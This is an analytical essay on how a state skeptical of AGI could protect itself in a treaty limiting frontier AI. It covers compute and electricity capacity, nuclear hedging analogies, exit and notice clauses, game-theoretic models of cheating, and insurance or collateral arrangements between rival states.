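Computing power would be China's weak point. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, slightly less than the leading sites had in mid-2024. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts this at 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest site. If each H100 equivalent performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the Horinger site could complete 10^26 operations in about 36 days. China could therefore do a large training run there, but it would have much less capacity than the United States for experiments and running the finished model.

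Huawei's main constraint is high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to move data quickly enough. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory of this kind as Huawei in 2026 and will still have 11 times as much in 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations, in an article against looser export controls, says importing three million H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. A skeptical China would therefore need to secure its chips before signing, since the believer could later cut off the supply.

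China is better placed on electricity. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* calculates that 30 gigawatts, the upper estimate of what American AI data centres will need by late 2027, is about 2.5% of China's generating capacity and 5% of America's. It would be around 25% of Japan's capacity, 50% of France's and 90% of Britain's. Few countries apart from China and the United States could hold that much power in reserve.

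Skills are harder to preserve than equipment. Engineers who have not trained a large model for five years will have forgotten some of what they knew, and some will have changed careers. A compute cap lets engineers keep practising on smaller models and working on better algorithms, whereas a research ban like the one in MIRI's draft would leave the state with chips but without people who know how to use them.

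### Japan and the nuclear option

States have hedged in this way with nuclear weapons. In *Never Say Never Again* (2002), Ariel Levite described nuclear hedging as keeping a viable option to acquire the bomb within several weeks to a few years. The state relies on its own technical capacity and stops short of building a weapon. In *Seeking the Bomb* (2022), Vipin Narang distinguished several kinds of hedging and classed Japan as an insurance hedger, a state that could build the bomb if the ally protecting it withdrew.

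In 1969 a Japanese foreign ministry planning paper recommended that Japan go without nuclear weapons for the time being but keep the economic and technical potential to make them. Japan ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1976 and accepts international inspections. It also reprocesses nuclear fuel and owns more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it stored in Britain and France. The official purpose is to generate electricity, but the same knowledge and some of the same materials would help Japan build a weapon sooner.

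Japan's example shows that a state can keep an option open for decades while obeying a treaty. Its plutonium has made its neighbours suspicious, but the treaty has survived.

The comparison with nuclear weapons doesn't hold for a state that catches up late. A state that builds its first bomb ten years after its rival still gains a deterrent, because the rival's larger arsenal doesn't stop one warhead from destroying a city. AGI that arrives even one year late may be worth little if the leader's systems are improving quickly. AI chips also lose relative value faster than plutonium does. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months. If that continued, a reserve equal to today's largest site would have about a tenth of the record site's capacity two years later.

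Japan also has an ally to protect it while it builds. A skeptic may have no such ally, and it needs protection from its own partner in the agreement. Japan would probably notice the event that made it reconsider, such as the withdrawal of American forces or a new nuclear test nearby, but CNAS warns that AGI's arrival may not be observable at all.

### The hedge looks like a plan to cheat

The same chips and staff that would let a trailing skeptic respond to a breakout would also let it carry one out. The believer can't tell which the skeptic intends, and that intention may change as soon as the skeptic takes AGI seriously.

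Gan's results for more equal rivals show how this could affect an agreement. In his main example, the follower mostly copies the leader. He then replaces the copying with the follower's own research, keeping its starting speed and six-month lag the same. The compute column in the table below follows from his rule that research speed grows with the square root of compute.

| Follower's own research, relative to the leader's | Share of the leader's compute this represents | Time to catch a halted leader | Last month an agreement can hold |
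|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 1.7% | 12.0 months | 18.9 |
| 0.27 | 7% | 9.1 months | 8.0 |
| 0.42 | 18% | 7.6 months | 2.5 |
| 0.71 | 50% | 6.0 months | never |
| 1.00 | 100% | 4.4 months | never |

Copying helps the follower less as the gap closes, but its own research keeps contributing, and speeds up as compute grows. A more self-reliant follower therefore leaves the leader less time to respond if the follower cheats. In Gan's example, the two countries will not pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating once that time falls below about 6.9 months. For a follower in the third row, the response time starts just above that limit and drops below it after two and a half months.

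A real hedge could have a worse effect, because a skeptic that added researchers and chips would go on copying, whereas Gan's follower gives up copying as its own research grows. If the skeptic's own research reached 0.42 of the leader's pace and copying continued at the original rate, Gan's equations give a catch-up time of about six and a half months, and the agreement could not start at his monitoring costs.

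A limit may become harder to sustain as the skeptic catches up, because once the two sides are level, any secret advance immediately puts one ahead. If the slightest lead were decisive, no amount of monitoring would deter cheating. If a decisive lead took six months of full-speed progress, an agreement still could not start. If it took nine months, the agreement would hold until month 5.7; if it took 12, until month 12.4; and if it took 18, until month 22.8.

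A stronger skeptic can also be a more reliable partner, because a follower that expects a larger share of control from a race gains more from a kept agreement and is less tempted to cheat. The agreement in Gan's model lasts until month 2.9 if the leader would win 60% of control, month 18.9 if the two would win equal shares, and month 25.7 if the leader would win 45%. A hedge that improved the skeptic's chances in a race would therefore offset some of the harm from the shorter catch-up time. Gan's model does not connect the two effects, so it can't show which is larger.

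If the skeptic is ahead, readiness mainly shortens the time it needs to restart after catching the follower cheating, which makes the agreement last longer. But a trailing believer may fear that the leader will use its idle staff and chips to break out of the agreement.

Cheaper monitoring would make hedging safer, but only up to a point. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement could start even if the follower had as much compute as the leader and was six months behind. By Gan's formulas, the agreement would last about five months.

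The skeptic can also save time without giving the believer reason for alarm. It could set up a testing body with access to the best models and decide in advance which results would make it act. If this let it recognise its mistake when the believer had covered a twentieth of the distance instead of a tenth, and then decide in one month instead of three, it would save about four and a half months in the fast case. With chips already in place and a four-month notice period, it would have its new model in month 11.5 instead of month 16, when the believer had covered 27% of the distance instead of 60%. A testing body costs far less than a gigawatt of idle chips and doesn't help the skeptic break out, but it saves time only if officials who doubt AGI agree to act on its findings.

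## Which exit and revision terms would protect it?

A state that doubts AGI and later changes its mind needs a lawful way to leave or revise the treaty. The treaty's terms determine how long it must wait, whether a state that already believed in AGI can object, and whether that other state can leave under the same terms.

### If the treaty has no exit clause

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets the default rules for leaving a treaty. China is a party. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it, though it accepts many of the rules as customary law. Under Article 54, a state can leave a treaty as the text provides, or at any time if all the parties agree. Under Article 56, a state can't leave a treaty that has no exit clause unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Even then, it must give 12 months' notice. A skeptic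 that signed a treaty without an exit clause would probably need its rival's consent to pursue AGI.

Article 62 also lets a state leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee. The original circumstances must have been "an essential basis of the consent of the parties", and the change must radically transform the obligations still to be performed. Energy Charter's *Sunset Clause (Article 47 of the ECT) in relation to Article 62* describes this as a well-established rule that states may invoke only in exceptional circumstances.

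Discovering that AGI is decisive would probably fail all three tests. The believer foresaw it, and may have wanted the limit for that reason. The skeptic may have consented because it thought AGI unimportant, but the believer didn't share that view, so it was not a basis of both parties' consent. And the skeptic would have the same duty to stay under the cap, though it would give up far more by complying.

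The International Court of Justice took a similarly strict view in 1997, when it ruled on Hungary's attempt to leave a treaty with Czechoslovakia about dams on the Danube. Hungary pointed to political upheaval, the project's reduced profitability and new environmental knowledge. The court found that the new knowledge was not completely unforeseen and that lower profits had not transformed the obligations. A skeptical state could say in the treaty that it signed on the assumption that AGI would not be decisive, but that sentence would also show that the parties had foreseen that AGI might be. The state would do better to ask for an express right to leave.

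### Withdrawal for extraordinary events

Finke surveys eight treaties or treaty regimes on nuclear weapons, missile defence, warships, biological weapons, climate and the ozone layer. None contains a condition under which the whole treaty ends because it has achieved its purpose. They mainly cover what happens when a state wants to leave before then.

Five of the eight agreements let a state withdraw after extraordinary events that jeopardise its supreme interests. The departing state decides for itself whether such events have occurred, so a skeptical state wouldn't have to convince anyone that AGI was decisive. The United States used this right to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 2002. Russia called the decision a mistake but did not dispute the US right to withdraw.

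Other states can still refuse to recognise a withdrawal. North Korea gave notice in 1993 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), suspended the notice one day before it took effect, and claimed ten years later that it had only one day left to serve. Many parties never accepted this claim. An agreement limiting frontier AI would need a rule that the notice period restarts in full after a suspension. Otherwise, a state that believes in AGI could use up most of its notice years before it wanted to leave.

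*How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) gives two reasons why withdrawal clauses should encourage states to join. A state can leave if its circumstances change, and a long notice period makes it harder for others to leave suddenly. These benefits conflict for the skeptic, because the notice period that protects it from the believer's sudden exit also delays its own exit.

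### How long should the notice be?

Finke bases his four-month recommendation on the case of an outside state that has bought enough chips for a frontier training run and begun building a data centre. The fastest recent build took about four months, so the signatories would be free of the limits by the time the outsider finished. Four months is fairly short compared with existing treaties, at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau examined in *Exit, No Exit* (2010).

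A rival inside the agreement may already have its data centres, so it could move much faster than the outsider in Finke's example. The table below compares notice periods with the response window in one version of Gan's model, where the window starts at 12 months and shrinks to 7.0 months after a year of pause. The values in the last column come from applying Gan's formula, and he does not report them himself.

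| Notice period | Where it applies | When it becomes longer than the response window |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | NPT, Biological Weapons Convention, New START | month 29 of the pause |
| 4 months | Finke's proposal | month 23 |
| 6 months | START, ABM Treaty | month 15 |
| 12 months | Paris Agreement, Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | from the start |

After five years of a full pause, the window would be about 16 days. These figures leave out the time the skeptic needs to decide and to train a model, so its real position would be worse. A notice period does the most harm when the skeptic suspects a breakout but can't prove it, because with proof it could suspend its obligations instead of withdrawing.

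### Should leaving cost something?

Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, study escape clauses, which let a country temporarily suspend its promises without breaking the agreement. In their model, two countries bargain over the penalty for using the clause and then repeatedly set their trade barriers, while unpredictable political pressure at home sometimes makes protection hard to resist. If the penalty is too low, countries use the clause constantly and the agreement achieves little, but if it is too high, a country under severe pressure abandons the agreement. With a moderate penalty, the country accepts the penalty, protects its industry for a while and returns with its reputation intact.

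They also argue that escape clauses make an agreement easier to reach. When states expect a deal to last, each bargains harder over its share. An escape clause makes the first division of the gains matter less.

A limit on frontier AI differs from a trade agreement in two ways. A country can reverse a tariff cut, but it can't easily undo a training run, because its researchers will keep what they learned even if it deletes the model. The penalty for leaving also works only while countries value their future dealings with each other, and a state that expects AGI may not. The state that doubts AGI would therefore need to collect any exit fee in advance.

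Requiring notice before exit can partly replace an exit fee. The believer has no reason to leave if the notice gives the skeptic a high enough chance of restarting in time. That chance must be at least 62% when AGI is decisive and dangerous, and 94% when it is decisive and safe, the same as the detection chances needed to deter a secret breakout.

A high exit fee could also stop the skeptic from leaving when it had good reason to. If it had accepted 40% of control but could win 50% in a race, it would gain 1.4 by leaving when AGI was decisive and safe, so any fee above 1.4 would deter it. If AGI was marginal, it would lose 0.55 by leaving even without a fee, because frontier development is expensive, so there is little need for a fee to deter frivolous exits.

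### Fixed terms and scheduled reviews

When a fixed term expires, the skeptical state is no longer bound by the limits and does not have to accuse anyone or explain itself. Expiry depends only on the date, so nobody has to judge whether AGI matters.

In *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (2019), Koremenos argues that a limited term can make a promise more reliable when the future is hard to predict. States keep to terms they can accept for a few years, then negotiate new ones. In a random sample of 234 agreements, 60% dealt with highly uncertain conditions, and limited terms were more common than unlimited ones. Her earlier *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005) describes duration clauses as insurance and finds that states use limited terms more as uncertainty and risk aversion increase.

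Her best example is the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which gave each exporting country a quota. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their dominance, while many African countries were rapidly increasing production and wanted flexible quotas. A limited term let both sides sign. Later agreements changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and by 1983 Brazil's share had fallen from 39.2% to 30.8%.

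The African exporters could grow more coffee at each new negotiation than before. A skeptical state whose AI program had declined would have less bargaining power at renewal than when it signed, so the limited term would help it much less than it helped the exporters.

The theory also assumes that states learn something before they renegotiate. Haftel and Thompson (2018) argue in *When Do States Renegotiate Investment Agreements?* that governments reopen investment treaties when they learn new information about the treaties' legal and political consequences. In Koremenos's model in *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, states learn from experience how an agreement divides the gains, but random variation in outcomes makes renegotiation less attractive. A full pause also holds back the evidence about AGI, so annual reviews could leave the skeptic as doubtful as before unless independent researchers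 kept testing existing models.

A review without an expiry date protects the skeptic even less. The parties judge the evidence together, and the limits continue unless both sides agree to change them, so the believer can block any change. If the limits instead lapsed unless both sides renewed them, the skeptic could end them by refusing to renew.

Short terms can also protect a skeptical state that leads in AI from a breakout it never detects. If the pause ends before a cheating follower has had time to overtake it, the leader can restart while still ahead. Followers need less time to catch up as chips accumulate, so later terms might have to be shorter than the first. This protection depends on the leader restarting. If it renews the pause without checking whether the follower has cheated, a series of short terms is no safer than one long pause.

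### The ban on bombing from balloons

In 1898 Russia suggested that the first Hague peace conference discuss a ban on dropping explosives from balloons. Armies had used balloons only on a small scale, though people speculated widely about what aircraft might do, according to lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons, 1899*. Delegates first favoured a permanent ban, but an American delegate, Captain William Crozier, proposed limiting it to five years. He argued that balloons could not be steered and carried too little to decide a battle, so their bombs would fall uselessly on soldiers and civilians alike. He thought later aircraft might shorten wars if they could strike accurately, so the conference should not rule them out based on what it knew in 1899.

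The conference accepted the five-year term. The ICRC's text of *Declaration (IV,1), to Prohibit, for the Term of Five Years, the Launching* also covers "other new methods of a similar nature" and binds the parties only in wars among themselves. The declaration took effect in September 1900. Britain was the only major power that did not sign.

The ban had lapsed by September 1905, and the Russo-Japanese War delayed the second conference until June 1907. *Hague Convention*, an encyclopedia entry, records that this conference extended the ban. The extension meant little, because Britain and the United States signed it but France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia did not. By then the French army had a steerable airship and Count Zeppelin was building large ones in Germany, while Britain was behind both. In 1911 Italy, which the ban did not bind, dropped the first bombs from an aeroplane, in Libya.

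The five-year term worked as Crozier wanted. States that had given up a weak weapon could reconsider once it looked useful, without having to prove that circumstances had changed. However, some of the powers with the best aircraft programs used the same freedom.

The declaration also restricted its signatories less than a frontier limit would. It banned dropping bombs in war but left states free to build aircraft, so they reached the expiry date with whatever capability they had chosen to develop. Years then passed before bombing mattered much in war. A state that has paused AI development would reach the end of the term without new models, and might have only a few months to catch up.

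### Automatic loosening

A treaty could also raise its limits automatically when some condition holds. Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria, ranked in this order: whether they track the real level of risk, whether they preserve sovereignty, whether the parties can verify them, and whether there is a precedent. His grades for six ways of ending or loosening a limit are below. He also considers having no such condition, which he grades low on sovereignty.

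| Condition | Tracks real risk | Preserves sovereignty | Verifiable | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A joint global AI project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
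| Parties set the condition later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

He uses "preparedness" to mean safety research and society's ability to cope with AI. It is hard to turn into a trigger for loosening the limits. He describes an experiment in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers, and none succeeded in all ten test cases. When its developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. Companies would also have an interest in meeting any condition on paper, while opponents of loosening could stage an incident to prevent it.

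Most of these conditions depend on AI becoming safer to develop. A doubting state that came to believe in AGI would have learned that it is powerful, perhaps before anyone had made it safe, in which case the limits would stay in place. The state could ask for a different trigger, such as a finding by independent testers that AI can do most of the work of AI researchers, though testers could only assess models that had been declared.

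The naval treaty that Britain, France and the United States signed in London in 1936 contained an automatic trigger for loosening one of its limits. It restricted battleship guns to 14 inches, but the limit would rise to 16 inches if any party to the earlier Washington treaty had not accepted the 14-inch limit by April 1937. Japan did not accept it, so the limit rose. This helped the United States, whose designers had prepared for the change and gave their new battleships 16-inch guns. Britain was also free to use the larger guns, but it had already ordered 14-inch guns for its next class and kept them to avoid delay.

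### Suspension when the rival cheats

If the believer breaches the treaty, the skeptic may be able to suspend its own obligations. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention allows this after a material breach, which includes violating a provision "essential to the accomplishment of the object or purpose of the treaty" (Trans-Lex, *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969*, 1969). Training a forbidden model would clearly qualify. The skeptic would usually notify the believer and wait three months before suspending, except in cases of special urgency.

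In practice, the injured state judges the breach first and the accused state denies it. In 2014, the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, but it suspended its own obligations only in February 2019. The suspension took effect at once, and the United States gave six months' notice of withdrawal at the same time. In 2023, Russia announced that it was suspending New START, alleging American violations, and the United States called the suspension invalid. A state that believes in AGI could make a false accusation in the same way to excuse restarting its own frontier AI development.

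A state that doubts AGI has a particular reason to take early signs of cheating seriously. Under Article 45, a state that knows of a breach and acts as though it accepts the breach can lose the right to suspend the treaty. Officials who dismiss a secret data centre because they think AGI is hype could therefore weaken their country's legal position as well as its response. The treaty could reduce this danger by allowing a response in stages. A state with credible suspicion of a breach might be allowed to prepare buildings, power and staff, but it could start training only after inspectors confirmed the breach. Preparing early would save months without letting an unproven accusation end the limit.

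### Finke's five-year agreement

Finke's recommendation combines several of these terms. The limit would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for loosening it. The conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the parties could not agree on them by the end of the five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it expire. Any party could withdraw earlier, with four months' notice, after extraordinary events.

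The withdrawal clause is the most valuable part of the agreement for a skeptical state, but Finke includes it mainly because a country outside the agreement might develop frontier AI. He would leave it out if no such country existed. Without it, a skeptic that changed its mind in the second year would have to wait three more years or persuade its rival to release it from the agreement.

His reasons for dropping the clause are not very strong. He cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty and the disputes over withdrawals from the NPT and the ABM Treaty. But the Washington treaty let any party end it after a minimum term without giving a reason, so its success supports a long commitment more than it supports having no exit. He also argues that signatories will want a plausible way out because their views of AI are likely to change quickly. The recommendation makes more sense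 given his assumption that every signatory regards AI as about as dangerous as nuclear war seemed in the 1960s, which means his agreement includes no skeptics.

Five years is also long compared with Gan's main example, where the two countries stop being willing to pay for enough monitoring after 18.9 months. The comparison is loose because AI could keep improving through better algorithms under Finke's cap, whereas Gan models a full pause. Still, a skeptical state would be safer with a shorter first term, unless inspections became much cheaper.

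### The believer can leave too

Any exit clause that protects a state that doubts AGI is also open to a state that expects it. The state that expects AGI has been following its development more closely, so it will probably know sooner when to leave. It may also have built data centres during the agreement to use once the limits end.

A lawful exit by a well-prepared rival can do a skeptic more than half as much harm as successful cheating. Under the payoffs used to calculate regret, a skeptic that can still win half of control loses nothing if the believer leaves openly and both sides race, because it gets what it would have got by refusing to sign. If its neglected program can win only 25%, it gets 2.8 instead of 5.8 in the dangerous world and 5.2 instead of 10.2 in the safe world. Its regret is then 3.0 or 5.0, compared with 5.2 or 9.4 after a breakout that it fails to answer.

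Removing the exits would not solve this, because a state convinced that AGI will be decisive may leave even if the treaty forbids it, while a law-abiding skeptic would stay. An exit clause at least gives the believer a reason to announce its departure. The announcement would suggest to the skeptic that the departing state expects a lot from AGI, since a state that expects little has no obvious reason to give up a limit that saves it money.

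The agreement also needs rules for how it ends. If the cap rose in steps, neither side could use all its accumulated chips for training at once, and the skeptic would have longer to copy what the leader had learned. Limiting the growth of compute during the agreement would help more, because it would stop the response window from shrinking. Neither term would help a skeptic that had let its expertise disappear, and that loss would be hard to avoid in a halt as long as the one Scher and colleagues envisage.

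### Could the two sides have unequal exit rights?

Ideally, the skeptic would have to give very little notice and the believer a great deal. Suppose the skeptic has no site ready and starts building when the believer gives notice. If building takes 12 months and training takes three, the skeptic has a new model after 15 months. Using Gan's restart times, it finishes before the believer only if the believer has given at least 3.8 months' notice after a one-year pause, 8.5 months after two years, or 11.4 months after three. Finke's four months' notice would be just enough after one year but far too short after two or three.

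Treaties often give states unequal duties. The NPT lets five countries keep nuclear weapons, and the Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. An unequal right to leave would be harder to agree on, because the believer would suspect that the skeptic planned to leave and speed up its own AI development. A rule that applied equally to both sides could have a similar effect. For example, any state that owned more than half of the parties' AI chips could be required to give 12 months' notice before leaving, while any other state would give three. This would protect a skeptic that was behind but disadvantage one that was ahead.

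*Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* explains that a state that expects to become more powerful gives up more by accepting high exit costs, because it may later want to leave or renegotiate from a stronger position. A state that believes in AGI expects it to bring a large shift in power and will bargain hard for an easy exit, while a skeptical state expects no such shift and may trade away its exit rights for a tariff cut.

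## Could the believer insure the skeptic against being wrong?

A state that doubts AGI could ask the believer for a form of insurance as well as exit rights. The believer would owe the skeptic benefits, access or protection if AGI proved decisive, and nothing otherwise. The limit would stay in place, but the skeptic would lose less if it turned out to be wrong about AGI.

### What the believer could promise

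The simplest promise would be access: the believer would let the skeptic's companies, hospitals and ministries use its best systems, perhaps at a fixed price. The believer could cut them off at any time if they used those systems over the internet. With the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, the skeptic could run copies on its own chips indefinitely. But it could also retrain them for military use, so the believer would be much more reluctant to share the weights.

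The believer could also promise the skeptic a share of the gains. Under a windfall clause, an idea from 2020, an AI company would pledge in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits. A government could likewise pledge a percentage of its tax revenue from AI. A transfer of technology, such as chip designs or training methods, would be harder to reverse than a pledge because engineers can't unlearn what they know, but the methods would soon be out of date.

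*Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests a narrower trade. The United States could give competitor states specialised AI models that help defenders more than attackers. In return, those states would stop certain high-risk AI development and refrain from stealing American model weights. This is meant to secure the American lead, so that the United States has room to slow down and work on safety. A state that accepted would be better protected but still behind the United States in AI.

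A seat in a joint project would give the skeptic some say over the technology. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes a frontier AI partnership for mid-sized economies, because the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing power and none of them could overcome that lead alone. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, lists an earlier plan for a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only body allowed to build the most advanced systems. Unlike money, a seat would also let a doubting state see early what those systems could do.

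Finally, the believer could give security assurances, meaning promises not to attack or coerce the skeptic, or to defend it against others.

Some of these terms share benefits and others share power, though the line between them is fuzzy. A hospital's use of a medical model is a benefit, while a vote on what to train next or a copy of the weights is closer to power. The difference strongly affects how much the believer gives up by offering each term and whether the skeptic can rely on it.

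### The price of a promise

Suppose the skeptic puts the chance of decisive AGI at 5% and the believer puts it at 50%. The believer promises to hand over one unit of something if AGI proves decisive. The skeptic values that promise at 0.05 today, while the believer expects to give up 0.5 on average. Both would prefer that the believer pay 0.2 in cash instead.

A promise is a better form of payment than cash only if

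p(skeptic) × v ≥ p(believer) × c,

where v is what the promised thing would be worth to the skeptic when it fell due, and c is what it would then cost the believer. With probabilities of 5% and 50%, v has to be at least ten times c. A skeptic at 1% would need a ratio of 50, and a skeptic at 20% a ratio of only 2.5. The skeptic is like a homeowner whose insurer thinks a flood is ten times as likely as he does. The cover will seem overpriced to him unless a flood would ruin him.

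Decisive AGI might well ruin the skeptic, and it would make the believer rich. Economists often assume that a given percentage change in income matters equally to rich and poor. Suppose both states have an income of 1 today, and AGI raises the believer's to 100 while the skeptic's stays at 1. If the believer then gave the skeptic 1% of its income, the skeptic's income would double. On the economists' assumption, the skeptic would gain about 69 times as much welfare as the believer lost, so the promise easily passes the test.

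The two states could both gain by enlarging the promise until the skeptic had 9.2 and the believer 91.8. At that point the believer is ten times as rich, and the last unit just meets the tenfold requirement. There is plenty of room for a bargain, because the skeptic would give up as much as 10% of its present income for the whole promise, for instance by accepting smaller tariff cuts, and the believer would settle for about 4%.

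Security assurances may be worth even more to the skeptic relative to what the believer gives up. A state facing subordination might give nearly everything it has to stay independent, while the believer would forgo only what it could gain by bullying a much weaker country.

The ratio is far worse if AGI makes the believer only about 30% richer, as the leader was on average in many of Sytsma's simulations. The believer would then lose almost as much from giving up a unit as the skeptic would gain from receiving it. AGI could still be decisive through military power, and the skeptic would find insurance against that very expensive.

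### Why the skeptic would rather sell

Unless the skeptic and the believer differ greatly in need, their different beliefs give the skeptic a reason to sell claims on AGI. For example, a certificate that pays 1 if AGI proves decisive might be worth 0.05 to the skeptic and 0.5 to the believer. If the skeptic sells one for 0.2, it expects to gain 0.15 and the believer expects to gain 0.3.

The amounts can become absurd. If AGI would make the believer 30% richer and leave the skeptic's income at 1, then under the income calculation the skeptic would promise to pay the believer 0.79 if AGI proves decisive, in return for somewhere between 8% and 21% of today's income. No government would sign such a contract openly, but a skeptic that accepts a smaller share of control in return for a tariff cut has done something similar. It is paid now and bears the loss only if AGI proves decisive, when it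 will already be badly off.

The best reason for a skeptic to buy insurance is that its 5% estimate may be wrong. Suppose the believer is willing to spend 2 on the skeptic's signature, and a promised unit would be worth the same to both states. The skeptic could take 2 in cash, or it could take 1 in cash and two promised units, whose expected cost to the believer is also 1. The second package would give the skeptic 3 if AGI proved decisive and 1 if it didn't. At 5%, that package is worth only 1.1, so the skeptic gives up 0.9 to insure against its own mistake. That is a lot, but the believer may be offering far more than the skeptic thinks its restraint is worth, and then the skeptic can give up the 0.9 and still gain from the deal.

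### Payment falls due when the payer is strongest

Ordinary insurance works because a court can make the insurer pay. If the believer insured the skeptic, the arrival of AGI would trigger the payment but also make the believer strong enough to refuse it, which is an acute commitment problem. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) raises this objection to windfall clauses, since no global sovereign exists to enforce them.

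This is unfortunate, because a promise that both sides trusted would also weaken the motive to race. Kapelko builds on Tan's model, in which the second state to finish gets a share S of the prize. Rushing to be first is worthwhile only when the prize exceeds

I / [(1 − 2S)π],

where I is the cost of development and π is the chance that the system is safe. If the loser gets nothing, the threshold is I/π. A guaranteed share of 25% doubles it and a share of 40% raises it fivefold. With an equal split, no prize is large enough to make coming first worth the cost.

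A promise has to be worth more if the skeptic doubts it will be enforced. If the skeptic thinks there is only a one-in-five chance that the believer will pay, the promised thing has to be worth 50 times as much to the skeptic as it costs the believer, instead of ten. But if the believer also expects to pay only one time in five, its expected cost falls to a fifth and the required ratio returns to ten. An unusually generous offer may therefore come from a believer that doesn't intend to pay.

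Kapelko's own solution relies on companies wanting future deals. A voluntary broker would arrange deals between AI companies, such as sharing chips or data, and spend its fees on safety research. It would exclude any company that cheated it from later deals. In his model, the strength of that threat is proportional to γ/(1 − γ), where γ is how much a company values the next period relative to the present one. An excluded company loses the equivalent of nine periods' gains at γ = 0.9, but only a ninth of one period's gains at γ = 0.1. This might work among companies that expect to need each other for years. But a state with decisive AGI would have little need for partners, so the threat of exclusion would fail when the skeptic most needed it.

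The believer could also deny that payment was due, because it may be impossible to prove that AGI was decisive. Some governments buy hurricane insurance that pays out when the wind passes a set speed, so nobody has to assess the damage. An AI agreement could similarly require payment when a measure such as the believer's share of world output passed a set level. But AGI might neutralise the skeptic's armed forces long before it affected economic statistics. And if the believer lost control of its own system, nobody would be left to make the payment.

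### Ukraine and the Budapest Memorandum

When the Soviet Union broke up, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads remained in Ukraine. Moscow kept the launch codes, so Ukraine could not readily have fired the warheads, though it might have gained control of them in time. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. The last warheads left for Russia in 1996.

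Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. The memorandum provided for consultations if anyone questioned the commitments, but Russia declined to attend those Ukraine requested in 2014. The signatories had promised to seek help from the UN Security Council only if an aggressor used or threatened to use nuclear weapons, and Russia has a veto there in any case. Britain and the United States later sent Ukraine extensive military aid, but the memorandum did not oblige them to fight.

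Ukraine did receive the nuclear fuel it was promised. Under a January 1994 agreement with Russia and the United States, Russia supplied fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations while the warheads were leaving, and the United States advanced $60 million towards the cost. Each side could stop if the other did. Russia kept its side of this staged exchange, but in 2014 it broke its security assurance, which depended on its continuing goodwill. A skeptic that gives up frontier AI for a security assurance would be relying on the same kind of promise, and the state making it might eventually be much stronger than Russia was in 2014.

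### Payment in advance and collateral

A skeptic that takes cash, chips or technology when it signs doesn't need to trust the believer to pay later, and it can spend the cash on latent capacity. But the believer would have to pay whether or not AGI mattered, so an advance payment is compensation rather than insurance. It may also be too small to make up for the coming shift in power, as Powell warned.

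A third party could hold the payment until it fell due. Iran and the United States did something like this in the 1981 deal that freed the American hostages in Tehran. They put $1 billion of Iran's frozen money in an account at a Dutch bank to pay American claims against Iran, and a tribunal in The Hague decided which claims were valid. American claimants received more than $2 billion over the years, from a government that had no diplomatic relations with theirs. Iran had promised to top up the account whenever it fell below $500 million, but it stopped in the 1990s, and the tribunal ruled in 2000 that it had broken that promise. The money already in the account was much more reliable than Iran's promise to add to it.

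A deposit for AGI would also deter the believer less as its income grew. If the believer set aside 10% of its present income and AGI then multiplied that income by 100, the deposit would equal 0.1% of its new income. The skeptic would still be glad of the money, but the threat of losing it would not restrain the believer. Shares in the believer's AI companies would better keep pace with its income, as long as its government didn't cancel them. The country holding the assets would also have to resist pressure from a state whose AGI gave it a decisive advantage.

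Joint control of computing sites uses the chips as collateral. Each state could hold keys to the other's hardware, as in the proposals Finke describes, or station staff at every large site. The skeptic could then stop the believer's program without suing anyone or asking for payment. This would work only if the skeptic were willing to do so and the believer could not secretly disable the controls.

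The parties could also spread their chips so that neither could advance alone. Suppose a dangerous training run needs 60% of all the chips to finish before the other side can react, and each side hosts half, so neither can do it. If better methods halve the required computing power each year, half the chips will be enough after about three months. If each side hosted only 10% and other countries hosted the remaining 80%, the safeguard would last about two years and seven months. The agreement would therefore have to keep moving chips out of both countries or restrict research on more efficient methods.

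The skeptic faces a trade-off among these remedies. A rich believer could easily provide money and access, but nobody can force it to. Keys, hosted chips and seats in a joint project are harder to take away, but the believer will demand much more in return for them because they reduce its power.

### What Plan A offers the weaker party

The most detailed public proposal is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, a July 2026 scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project recommends this plan but doesn't predict that it will happen. The project puts the chance of something like it at 5–20%, according to an 80,000 Hours Podcast interview with its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026).

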